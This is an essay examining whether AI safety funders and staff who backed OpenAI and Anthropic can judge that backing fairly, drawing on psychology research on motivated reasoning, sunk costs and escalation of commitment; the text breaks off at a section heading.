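# Motivated reasoning in the AI safety community's judgment of OpenAI and Anthropic

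## How the AI safety community came to back OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, funders, writers and organisations who work to prevent advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. From 2017, people in it gave money, staff and public approval to OpenAI and later to Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude. Both are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable AI models. The community was therefore helping to build the technology it feared, mostly in the hope that worried people would build it more carefully than others. Many of those who helped now argue about whether they did more good than harm, and some critics suspect that the helpers cannot judge this fairly.

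The AI safety community overlaps heavily with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping that do the most good. Its adherents came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, and directed donations and careers toward it. The two groups are still distinct, since many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and many safety researchers have never called themselves effective altruists. But they share the habit of asking how to do the most good, and two of Anthropic's founders had it as doctoral students. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* describes Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan sharing a car in those years and spending the ride discussing which charitable causes could do the most good.

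Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work, matters more than any other organisation to the early part of this history. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, but the older name appears in documents from the period.

The community backed the labs with money, staff, board service, and public endorsement. These often came together. A funder who takes a board seat also vouches for the lab, and a respected researcher who joins may help its reputation as much as its research.

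### OpenAI and the grant of 2017

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit, with a mission to build safe AI and to spread the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could decide how to spend it. It was much larger than Open Philanthropy's other grants in the field.

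The $30 million came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director. He was to oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work jointly with one other director, and planned to visit the office about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from what the money would pay for. It also vouched publicly for OpenAI's leadership, writing that the leadership "appears to be highly value-aligned with us".

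On this evidence, saying that the AI safety community "helped found" OpenAI, as people sometimes do, overstates its role. OpenAI had existed for more than a year when Open Philanthropy's grant arrived, and it had other significant sources of money. OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger arrangement. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed the importance of distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy had disagreed, thinking this might turn out to be wrong, for instance if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents, but by 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement that remained.

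The AI safety community had ties to OpenAI before it had a seat on the board. OpenAI's leaders were themselves concerned about the risks of advanced AI, and two of its researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were already technical advisors to Open Philanthropy. There were further personal ties as well. These ties don't make the community a co-founder of OpenAI, but "early backer" is accurate. That is still a serious role, because the field's main funder paid part of OpenAI's costs and took a share in governing it.

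### The departure from OpenAI and the first money for Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. Dario had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, and did not trust them to control such a powerful technology. Some added that personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, contributed. These are recollections from people with a side in the quarrel, but the two explanations are compatible.

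Other OpenAI employees left with Anthropic's seven founders. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* reported that at least nine OpenAI colleagues had joined the two Amodeis by the time the company announced its first funding.

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn (Anthropic, 2021). Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was by then one of the best-known funders of work on AI risk. Moskovitz also invested, under his own name rather than through Open Philanthropy. Investors from outside the AI safety community included Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

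The investors who funded Anthropic in 2021 bought shares, whereas the 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit, gave the donor no ownership. If Anthropic did well, its investors stood to become much richer, whether or not it made the world safer. So did employees who received shares as part of their pay.

### Recruitment and the FTX investment

Staff were probably as important as money. A new lab that wanted to compete with OpenAI needed scarce researchers, and the community had some who already believed in the stated mission. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many also came from effective altruism. The company was still small in April 2022, when it announced its second funding round and said its team had around 40 people.

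Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's second funding round, which raised $580 million. He was then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of the largest donors in effective altruism. Two of his colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, and Tallinn invested again. According to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026), FTX paid $500 million of this for 13.5% of the company in late 2021, some months before the public announcement. That price implies a valuation of about $3.7 billion.

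FTX collapsed in November 2022, when a rush of withdrawals exposed an $8 billion shortfall in its customers' accounts. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 to help repay customers, so FTX no longer owns a stake in the company.

Whether the FTX money counts as backing from the AI safety community is debatable. Bankman-Fried shared the community's fears about powerful AI, and Grigera Naón reports that mutual acquaintances introduced him to Dario Amodei shortly after Amodei left OpenAI. But the community did not decide what FTX bought, and FTX presumably hoped to profit from its 13.5% stake in Anthropic. Counting the money greatly increases the community's share of Anthropic's early funding, because FTX supplied roughly 70% of the $704 million raised in the first two rounds. The question matters less to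 the company's origins, because Anthropic had its founders, its first staff and $124 million before FTX invested.

"Helped found" is therefore a fair description of the community's role in Anthropic. A prominent donor to AI safety work led the company's first funding round within about five months of its start, and most of the early employees came from the same circles. The phrase may even be too weak, since some of the founders belonged to the community themselves. Dario Amodei had advised the community's largest funder while he was at OpenAI. It is hard to separate the backers from the people they backed here, though the distinction is reasonably clear for the 2017 grant.

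None of this means that the community ran Anthropic or kept funding it. Billions of dollars came later from commercial investors, including Amazon. The community's endorsement lasted longer than its share of the funding. Nolan writes that for most of Anthropic's first five years, the company counted people who worked on AI safety among its closest allies. The community also kept a role in Anthropic's governance. The company set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and have included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the trust can generally choose a majority of the directors.

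### The stock market debut of November 2026

That document was the prospectus for a sale of shares to the public. It describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, whose directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Nolan quotes the prospectus's warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which few companies are likely to have told prospective shareholders.

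Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had priced them at $83 and raised $81.3 billion, the most that any company has raised in an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 and rose as high as $114.99, which for a while valued the company at more than $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, valuing the company at about $1.76 trillion (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

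The shares then fell as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closed at $81.91, below the IPO price of $83, as Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. With the number of shares unchanged, that close valued the company at a little under $1.5 trillion. The company's value had fallen by about $700 billion in less than a week, from the peak on the first day to the low on 24 November.

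The slump did not last. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) shows the shares at $112.71 on 2 December. *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports that two days later they set a new record of $124.17 and almost at once fell back to $114.44. Any estimate of what an early stake in Anthropic is worth therefore needs a date, and possibly a time of day.

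Even at its lowest price so far, Anthropic was worth several hundred times the $3.7 billion that FTX's purchase implied. Early investors and staff became very rich, at least on paper, and the founders have said they will give away most of their own shares. But the alliance that had helped build the company was dissolving, and by the day of the listing some prominent people in AI safety had openly broken with Anthropic.

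### What "net positive" means

Arguments about this history are usually about whether the backing was "net positive", meaning that it did more good than harm compared with what would have happened otherwise. Most of the difficulty is in judging what would have happened otherwise.

Suppose a woman lends her brother her old car for a year. He uses it to get to a better job across town, but he also backs it into a neighbour's wall. The loan was net positive if the year went better overall than it would have if she had refused. What would have happened if she had refused is called the counterfactual. He might have taken the bus and got the same job, in which case the loan only added a broken wall. Or he might have bought a motorbike and broken his leg. She can only imagine how that year would have gone, and because she lent him the car, she may be inclined to imagine it going badly.

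The effect of funding the labs is harder to judge, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI had other funders in 2017, so without Open Philanthropy's grant it might have developed in much the same way, but without Karnofsky on its board. In that case the grant did little harm, and any good he did as a director counts in its favour. But the grant may also have made OpenAI respectable to talented people who would otherwise have stayed away, which would make it partly responsible for how fast the lab later moved. Anthropic's case is harder still. Without Tallinn's round, the founders might have raised the same money from people like Schmidt, or started smaller and never caught up. They might also have returned to OpenAI to argue for caution from inside, or given up on frontier models and done safety research at a university. The community's money changed little if the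 founders would have raised the same amount elsewhere. But if they would never have caught up, judging its effect means deciding whether the world is better or worse for having a second leading lab, which is most of what the two sides disagree about.

The evidence is relevant to all of these accounts but is not enough to show which is right, so a good deal is left to judgment. The people with the most relevant knowledge are often the ones who approved the grant, bought the shares, took the jobs or told their friends to apply. Ignoring them would mean losing much of what anyone knows about the decisions. But an unfavourable verdict would also hurt them most, because they could lose money or reputation, or have to accept that they had made a catastrophe more likely. It is therefore unclear how far to trust them when their verdict is favourable.

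## What motivated reasoning is and what the charge claims

Psychologists use "motivated reasoning" to mean reasoning that is biased, usually without the person's knowledge, towards the conclusion they want. When people distrust a favourable verdict from someone who helped OpenAI or Anthropic, they usually suspect that the person weighed the evidence sincerely but found what suited them, rather than that the person lied.

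Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is the starting point for most later research. It distinguishes two kinds of goal that people bring to a question: accuracy goals, where they want the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want a particular answer. The same person can have both. For example, a funder reviewing a past grant to a lab wants to know whether it worked, because she has more grants to make, but she also hopes that it did.

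People generally reason better when they are motivated to be accurate. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence from an imaginary murder trial. Those who expected to have to justify their views to others were less swayed by the evidence they read first. Telling people this only after they had read the evidence made no difference.

Wanting to be accurate does not stop people from wanting a particular conclusion, though. Ellen Berscheid and colleagues had people watch a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. The viewers paid more attention to that person and remembered more about them, as people do when they want to get something right. They also liked that person better, and the extra attention did not account for the liking. Years of close study by a lab's backers are therefore poor evidence that they judge it accurately.

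A central point in Kunda's account is that people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a case that would convince a neutral observer, and if they cannot, they usually give up the conclusion. But they don't notice that they have drawn on only part of what they know, and that if they had wanted the opposite conclusion, they might have built a case for it just as well. Kunda borrows the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

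A 1959 experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith suggests how tight the limit can be. They got people to describe a dull task as very enjoyable and exciting. On a scale from −5 to 5, people who had not had to praise the task rated it at −0.45, and those who had praised it rated it at 1.35. The second group had talked themselves into liking the task mildly, far less than they had claimed. Similarly, a backer of OpenAI cannot talk herself into believing that the company stayed small, but she can believe, for quite respectable reasons, that it would have grown just as fast without her.

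### How a wish steers a judgment

Kunda suggests that a wish may bias reasoning only by leading people to ask whether the conclusion they hope for is true. They then look mostly for cases that fit it, as people ordinarily do when testing an idea. Sanitioso found in 1989 that people recalled more of their own outgoing behaviour when he asked whether they were extraverted than when he asked whether they were introverted, and they rated themselves as more extraverted. A funder who asks "Did our seat on OpenAI's board do any good?" will think back over the meetings and probably find an example. If she asks "Did our money make OpenAI stronger?" she will probably find evidence for that too. Both answers could be yes, so her overall verdict may depend on which question occurred to her.

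What people want to be true also affects how hard they test each piece of evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both groups found more fault with the study that went against them. Their complaints about small samples and missing controls were sensible, but they raised them mainly against the unwelcome result. By the end the two groups were further apart than before. However, when people had read only one study and had not yet received a list of criticisms, they all moved towards its conclusion, including those who disliked it. Kunda takes this to mean that people refute unwelcome evidence if they can and accept it otherwise.

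The third step is deciding when to stop. People adding up a restaurant bill tend to check the sum again if the total seems too high and pay if it seems pleasantly low. Any given sum may be correct, but the errors left uncorrected will mostly be in the customer's favour. Kunda credits Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues with the idea that a wish can "freeze" a line of thought at a convenient point. A backer who has found three reasons to think that the world would be worse without Anthropic may feel that she has done enough. If those reasons had pointed the other way, she might have kept looking for a fourth that changed her conclusion.

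Kunda emphasized memory most, arguing that people search it selectively for whatever supports the conclusion they want. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, review the later research and find that people remember congenial information only slightly better, and not in every study. Sometimes people remember unwelcome facts very well because they want to be able to rebut them. The research most clearly supports the claim that people test evidence unevenly. Researchers still disagree about whether a wish mainly changes how people reason or how long they reason, and Hutmacher and colleagues think it may well do both.

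Motivated reasoning doesn't require an audience. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, an essay on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, argues that we mostly fool ourselves. Some people think humans evolved motivated reasoning to win arguments, but the essay argues that this explains only some cases. Its main example is somebody playing a computer game alone at ten in the evening, who convinces himself that this turn is not a natural stopping point and that half an hour less sleep won't hurt. If the essay is right, a backer who privately asks whether she made a mistake is not much safer from motivated reasoning than one who defends herself in public.

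### Five other explanations

A lab's supporter can be wrong, or can look biased without being so, for reasons that have little to do with what they want to be true. Five of these reasons are easy to confuse with motivated reasoning, and they call for different remedies.

Motivated reasoning favours conclusions a person wants to be true, whereas confirmation bias favours what they already believe, whether or not they want it to be true. For example, a researcher who decided years ago that nothing could stop a race between the labs may show confirmation bias by reading every new model as further proof, even though she would much rather be wrong. In practice the two biases usually favour the same conclusions, since most people would like their beliefs to be true.

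A conflict of interest comes from a person's position, whether or not it biases their judgment. An Anthropic employee who owns shares in the company and assesses its safety rules has a conflict of interest even if her assessment is faultless. Removing the conflict can leave the bias in place. A trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, with no money in the company, could still judge the company too kindly out of friendship or pride.

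A misjudgment can also be an honest error. Someone who approved money for a lab in 2017 may have misjudged how fast its models would improve simply because it was hard to foresee. Such errors should sometimes favor the lab and sometimes count against it, so a long run of mistakes that all favor it would suggest another cause. But choosing among options can produce one-sided errors even when the estimates are unbiased. Suppose a funder makes rough, unbiased estimates of the value of twenty possible grants and picks the one that looks best. Her estimate for that grant is probably too high, because a grant she happened to overestimate is more likely to come top. The grant will therefore tend to disappoint her later, even though she only wanted to pick the best one.

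Someone who deliberately spins the facts knows that the account is misleading. A lab's press officer who has seen bad test results and calls them encouraging is deceiving other people but not himself, and his private emails would contradict his press release. A motivated reasoner believes what she says in public and would say the same in private, which is one reason leaks and subpoenas are good at exposing spin but not much use for detecting motivated reasoning.

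Self-selection can make a group look biased even when each member has reasoned well. Suppose a hundred safety researchers considered joining Anthropic in 2021 and disagreed, for decent reasons, about whether a new lab was a good idea. Those who liked the idea would be more likely to join. A survey of the staff a year later would show strong approval but almost nothing about what the original hundred had thought. Self-selection also affects the group of people who write about the labs' benefits, since many of them chose that work because they already believed in it.

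### Why motivated reasoning is hard to prove

To show that a wish swayed someone's judgment, one has to show that the judgment would have been different without it. This is difficult even in a laboratory. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise the two designs that researchers most often use to study motivated reasoning in politics. In one, everyone reads about the same study, but half are told that it reached a conclusion their side likes and half that it reached one their side dislikes. In the other, everyone gets the same information, but the researchers vary which party endorses it. If people think better of the version that suits their side, researchers usually infer that they reasoned from their wishes. Tappin and colleagues object that changing the conclusion or the endorsement also changes things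 other than the wish, any of which could affect the reasoning.

What people already believe is the most important of these. A man who has weighed about 80 kilos for years steps on a hotel scale, and it reads 95. He decides that the scale is broken. This might be vanity, but he also has good reason to doubt the scale, and he would have had equally good reason if it had read 65. Someone who sees only his reaction to the unwelcome number cannot tell whether he rejected it out of vanity or because of what he knew about his weight. Similarly, a person who has solid grounds for thinking a policy works has some grounds for suspecting a study that finds it doesn't.

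The problem is probably worse for the labs' backers than for voters, because many backers acquired their stake because they already believed in the case for a safety-minded lab. If they find that case convincing now, the stake may have swayed them, or they may still hold their original belief.

Researchers have found partial ways around the difficulty. In a 1987 study, Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who presumably had similar prior beliefs about caffeine but nothing to fear from the article, consumption made no difference. The gap among women also disappeared when the article described the risk as minor. Hutmacher and colleagues report that Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people separately what they believed about a policy and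 what they wanted, and hid a study's results from some of them before they judged its methods. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to the bias. This doesn't quite settle the matter, since people may have formed their beliefs to suit their wishes. Still, the basic effect has turned up repeatedly with different subjects and methods, and even critics of the usual designs don't generally think that wishes have no influence.

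Scholars also disagree about whether testing evidence unevenly is a fault. Some philosophers and psychologists argue that if you came by your views sensibly, you are right to examine contrary claims more harshly, because they are more likely to contain a mistake. Others answer that a study's methods are good or bad regardless of who likes the result. Hutmacher and colleagues think that experiments cannot decide this, because it is a question about how people ought to reason. Applying the first view to the labs is circular, because much of the argument is about whether the backers came by their views sensibly.

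No one has run such an experiment on OpenAI or Anthropic. It would have required assigning shares, jobs and board seats at random in 2021 and asking the recipients five years later what they thought of the companies. The charge against the backers therefore has to rest on an argument from similar cases.

### The charge and the objections to it

Critics rarely set the charge out in full, but it can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

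1. Many of the people who judge whether backing the labs was net positive have a personal stake in the answer.
2. Stakes like theirs bend people's judgment in comparable settings.
3. The question is open enough to leave room for such bending.
4. The checks that the AI safety community already has do not correct it.

Therefore, favourable verdicts from these people deserve less weight than they would otherwise get.

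Effective altruists have made a broader version of this charge against their own movement. They point out that its members badly want to believe they can do a great deal of good, that work on the distant future brings little feedback to correct them, and that most arguments for any kind of work come from people who have chosen to do it. As a test, they propose that careful outsiders recheck organisations' estimates of their own impact, which should usually come out lower if motivated reasoning is common. Some rechecks have produced lower figures, but a funder that picks the grants that look best out of twenty will also tend to overestimate their impact, even without wishful thinking. The critics also admit that they may have chosen their examples selectively. Others in the movement reply that some organisations may just be bad at their work, in which case urging them to be less biased will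 not help.

Many people who judge the labs have a stake in the verdict, including the labs' critics. Someone who warned against Anthropic in 2021, or who turned down a job there and watched former colleagues become rich, would like to have been right. Writers who have built a following by attacking the labs would lose some of it if they changed their minds. If having a stake is a reason to discount a verdict, that applies to unfavourable verdicts too.

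This objection is right that the charge, as critics usually put it, is one-sided, but the two discounts need not be equal. A critic's stake is mostly her reputation, while a backer may have reputation, friends, salary and shares all favoring the same conclusion. Having helped cause a catastrophe would also be much more painful to accept than having been too gloomy. But the discounts vary from person to person, and somebody who made a single grant years ago and owns no shares may have less at stake than a full-time critic.

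The second premise depends on experiments about sunk costs, identity, friendship and money, and the settings of those experiments may differ too much from the AI safety community's for the results to carry over. Someone who spends a few minutes rating a study about caffeine is not much like a researcher who has thought about AI for ten years. Many in the community have also read widely about bias and take pride in changing their minds, which probably helps at least a little.

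In the discussion under *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a commenter who has studied the brain mechanisms involved says that identifying as a rationalist, someone who makes a point of reasoning well, gives some resistance to motivated reasoning but not immunity. The resistance depends on how much people enjoy finding out that they were wrong, and most people enjoy being right much more. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, some studies find that open-minded thinking and scientific skill reduce the bias, while others find that people use their skill to defend what they already thought. Expertise is not reliable protection either, since clinical psychologists also tend to seek out information that supports their first diagnosis. The experiments therefore give good reason to expect some bias among the backers, but hardly any idea of how much.

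**Room for bias.** People's wishes influence their judgment most when the evidence is ambiguous, as it is about the counterfactual. The same commenter describes motivated reasoning as a tiebreaker on questions that are hard to resolve. Its effect can be larger than that, because a verdict on the labs combines several estimates, and a small bias in each can add up to a large one.

For example, suppose that backing a lab did 10 units of harm by speeding up a dangerous technology. Suppose also that the backing had a 50% chance of making the lab more careful. If it did, there was a 40% chance that the rest of the industry would follow, which would prevent 30 units of harm. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.4 × 30, or 6 units. The ratio of benefit to harm is 0.6, so the backing did more harm than good in expectation.

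Suppose a sympathetic appraiser raises each of the three estimates by 20%. She puts the first chance at 60%, the second at 48%, and the harm prevented at 36 units. The benefit is then about 10.4 units and the ratio 1.04, so the backing now seems to have done slightly more good than harm. Nobody could show that any of her three figures was unreasonable, because nobody can tell, for example, whether the chance of influencing a lab was 50% or 60%. The more estimates are multiplied together, the less each one has to be raised. If there were five, raising each by about 11% would be enough.

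People who study bias in views about AI risk make a similar point about the reasoning that comes before any numbers. A person chooses how to frame the problem, then decides what to read, how far to believe it, and whose opinion to trust. Slight biases at each stage can add up to a strong bias in the conclusion. They add that the bias may go in either direction, since some people are attached to a bright future and others to seeing themselves as brave enough to face doom. Some readers reply that experts can occasionally understand every side of a dispute and be rightly confident, and that a few people are not confident enough.

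This arithmetic assumes that all the shading goes the same way, whereas honest errors would partly cancel. It also applies to critics. If the true ratio were 1.5 and a critic shaded each of the three estimates down by 20%, she would get 0.77 and condemn a good decision. Some conclusions are too strong for shading of this size to reverse. If an appraiser shaded each of the three estimates up by 20% and reported a ratio of 3, the true ratio would still be about 1.7. Susceptibility to bias therefore matters most when the true ratio is close to 1, and people who think the labs have been enormously good or enormously bad for the world will not think it is.

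**Existing checks.** The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because the community has checks on its judgment. Its members argue constantly and in public, and they often reward criticism of their own side. People who expect to defend a view tend to form it more carefully, as Tetlock's murder-trial experiment suggests. Some prominent people in AI safety have broken openly with Anthropic, which would be surprising if wishes had outweighed everything else.

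However, Tetlock's warning worked only when it came before the evidence, and many backers had committed themselves long before anyone asked them to account for the results. Public debate also tests whether a case is plausible, and motivated reasoners produce plausible cases. The audience may share the wish too. If ten friends each feel surer because the other nine agree, they have far fewer than ten independent opinions. When Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death-penalty experiment in 1984, urging people to be objective had no effect on the bias, but asking them what they would have thought of the same study if it had found the opposite removed it. The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that the existing checks do nothing, but those checks seem better at catching bad arguments than at catching good arguments that all favor one side. Outside reviewers and criteria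 written in advance might do better.

### Less weight does not mean false

Even if all four premises hold, they do not show that the favourable verdicts are wrong. A mother who testifies that her son was at home during a burglary has an obvious motive to say so. The jury will rely on her less than it would on a stranger, but concluding that the son was out would be foolish, because she would have the same motive whether he was at home or not.

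How much to discount a person's verdict depends on how often they would give it even if it were false. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the backing was net positive or not. Suppose also that a disinterested appraiser would reach a favourable verdict 80% of the time if the backing was net positive, and 20% of the time if it was not. Her favourable verdict should make the reader 80% confident that the backing was net positive. A backer who strongly wants it to have been net positive might reach a favourable verdict 95% of the time if it was, and 70% of the time if it was not. The backer's favourable verdict should raise the reader's confidence only to about 58%.

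The charge tends to leave out that a biased person's verdict is stronger evidence when it goes against her bias. On these figures, which are also invented, an unfavourable verdict from the same backer should lower the reader's confidence to about 14%, compared with 20% after an unfavourable verdict from the disinterested appraiser. This is because the backer would very rarely conclude against her own interest unless the conclusion were true. Similarly, praise from a committed critic of the labs would be stronger evidence than her blame.

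The discount applies only to what a reader takes on trust. If a backer cites a document or gives an argument that readers can check step by step, they can judge it for themselves, and her shares in Anthropic don't affect its quality. On the counterfactual, though, readers often have little evidence besides the judgment of people who were there.

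## Sunk costs and the 2017 grant to OpenAI

People who have put money or years into a project often find it hard to call it a mistake. This sunk cost effect is probably the most familiar reason to distrust people's judgments of their own past decisions. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI is a good test of this suspicion because the funder published its reasons at the start and two of the people most responsible for the grant later defended it in public.

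A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has spent and cannot get back. Suppose a man has spent £3,000 restoring an old boat, which is worthless until it floats, and needs another £1,000 to finish the job. He should finish if the boat would then sell for £1,500, even though he will have lost £2,500 overall, but stop if it would sell for only £800. The £3,000 is gone either way, so it should not affect his decision. The sunk cost effect is people's tendency to be keener to continue something because they have already spent money, time or effort on it.

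Escalation of commitment is the related habit of putting more into a failing course of action because you chose it yourself. It can happen even when you have spent none of your own money. If the man only talked his sister into buying the boat, he may still urge her to keep going, because giving up would show that his advice was bad.

But carrying on is often sensible, and from outside it can look just like the sunk cost effect. A funder might stay with a grantee after a bad year because the organisation could become important later, and leaving would end any chance of influencing it. Economists call this option value. The funder might also worry that a reputation for leaving would make other organisations wary of it. Or it may have learned how the grantee works, so another year of involvement would achieve more than the first did. These reasons are all about the future, and they would be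 just as good if someone else had paid for the first few years.

### What the experiments found

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested whether the price people paid for theatre tickets affected how often they used them. They sold season tickets to the first 60 people who came to a university theatre's ticket window, and gave some of them, at random, $2 or $7 off the normal price of $15. Everyone held the same tickets, so the three groups should have gone equally often if the price already paid had no effect. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, while the discounted groups used 3.32 and 3.29. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

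The demonstration is neat but small. After Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who had come as couples, each group had fewer than 20 members. Price made no significant difference over the whole season. The gap in the first half was significant only on a one-tailed test, which checks only for a difference in the predicted direction and so is easier to pass.

Arkes and Blumer also asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar could not detect. A rival then brought out a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish their own plane. When the company had spent nothing and an employee proposed such a plane, only 10 of 60 would have paid for it.

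The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sunk costs, because the groups were offered different deals. The first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. The others could get a $1 million plane for $1 million or, in a follow-up, a $10 million plane for $10 million. Some students in the first group may simply have thought that finishing was cheap.

Arkes and Blumer also gave the same two stories to other students and asked how likely the plane was to succeed financially, a question that matters more for judgments about the labs. Students who had already spent the money in their story answered 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for those who had not. Having spent the money therefore went with more optimism about the plane, as well as more willingness to finish it. The first average is about a fifth higher, roughly the amount of shading that made a harmful grant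 look beneficial in the invented example above. Sunk costs may not explain the whole difference, because an almost finished plane might really be a slightly better prospect than an idea.

Knowing about the sunk cost effect did not seem to help people avoid it. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips on the same weekend, one that had cost them $100 and one that had cost $50 but that they expected to enjoy more. About a third chose the more expensive trip, and students who had learned about sunk costs in an economics course that term were no less likely to do so. This is mildly discouraging for the AI safety community, which hopes to protect itself from bias by reading about it.

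The evidence on escalation begins with an experiment that Barry Staw published in 1976. Business students imagined working for a declining company that had to give extra development money to either its consumer products or its industrial products. Some students chose which part got the money, while others read that someone else had chosen. They all then saw five years of results, in which the chosen part had either recovered or kept losing money, and were asked to divide another $20 million between the two parts. When the chosen part had kept losing money, students who had chosen it themselves gave it far more than students who had not.

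This result has not held up well. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers repeated the experiment in Economics and Business Review (2021) with 365 Polish speakers, about 50% more people than in the original, and found no escalation. Participants gave more money to whichever part was doing better. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) used experimental economics methods and found that people did react differently to bad news when they were responsible for the investment and the news came with a financial loss.

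In the original study, Staw asked the students who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues left this out of the Polish version because it was not part of the hypothesis and might have affected the results in other ways. The omission may matter, because putting one's reasons in writing could be what makes a choice hard to disown. Open Philanthropy published about 1,700 words of reasons for its grant, so its position is closer to that of Staw's students than to that of the Polish volunteers.

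In 2012 Dustin Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of many studies on what causes escalation. Researchers now cite it as evidence that people escalate in their private lives, in business, in politics and in gambling. But many of the studies share a weakness that combining them does not remove. In a design like Staw's, the students who chose industrial products presumably thought them the better investment, while many of those who inherited that choice would have picked the other part of the company. When the first group later gives industrial products more money, they may be acting on an opinion they still hold, with no wish to justify themselves. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind in 2009. The labs' backers are hard to study for the same reason.

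Results on sunk costs proper are also mixed. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment by Negrini, Riedl and Wibral in which the same people showed the usual effect when answering hypothetical questions and the reverse effect when making actual decisions. In another study they cite, doctors kept patients on a failing treatment that they would not have started for a new patient with identical symptoms. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2020), Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell had people work for a lottery ticket, then offered to swap it for one that was better in every respect. Most people swapped, but 23% kept the worse ticket. The general tendency to overvalue what one owns accounted for only about a third of this.

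The sunk cost effect therefore seems to be real, but smaller and less reliable than commonly believed. There is even weaker evidence that people escalate their commitment to a decision because they were personally responsible for it, and this claim matters more for the charge against the labs' backers.

### What Open Philanthropy hoped to get for its money

Open Philanthropy was open about making the grant more for influence than for research. It wanted to be close to one of the few organisations trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted that description best. It expected such organisations to be essential for creating places to do technical safety research and for making that research respectable. On OpenAI's board, Karnofsky planned to argue for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and for serious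 study of future policy problems.

Open Philanthropy knew the size of the grant would surprise people. It explained that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. That forecast has held up well. It also wrote that it was willing to spend heavily for "a relatively small chance of very large impact". Most bets of that kind fail, so a failure is only weak evidence that the bet was unwise. But a funder can explain away almost any disappointing grant this way.

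Hoffman did not accept the case in 2017. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, he noted that some people thought the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI expected to have. He argued that if the money meant so little to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. That argument still holds up. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he added that OpenAI might draw attention and money away from organisations working on the safety of AI much more capable than people. He also thought it likely that OpenAI itself was mostly not working on anything relevant to such systems, a guess that has not held up.

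### Whether the grant sped OpenAI up

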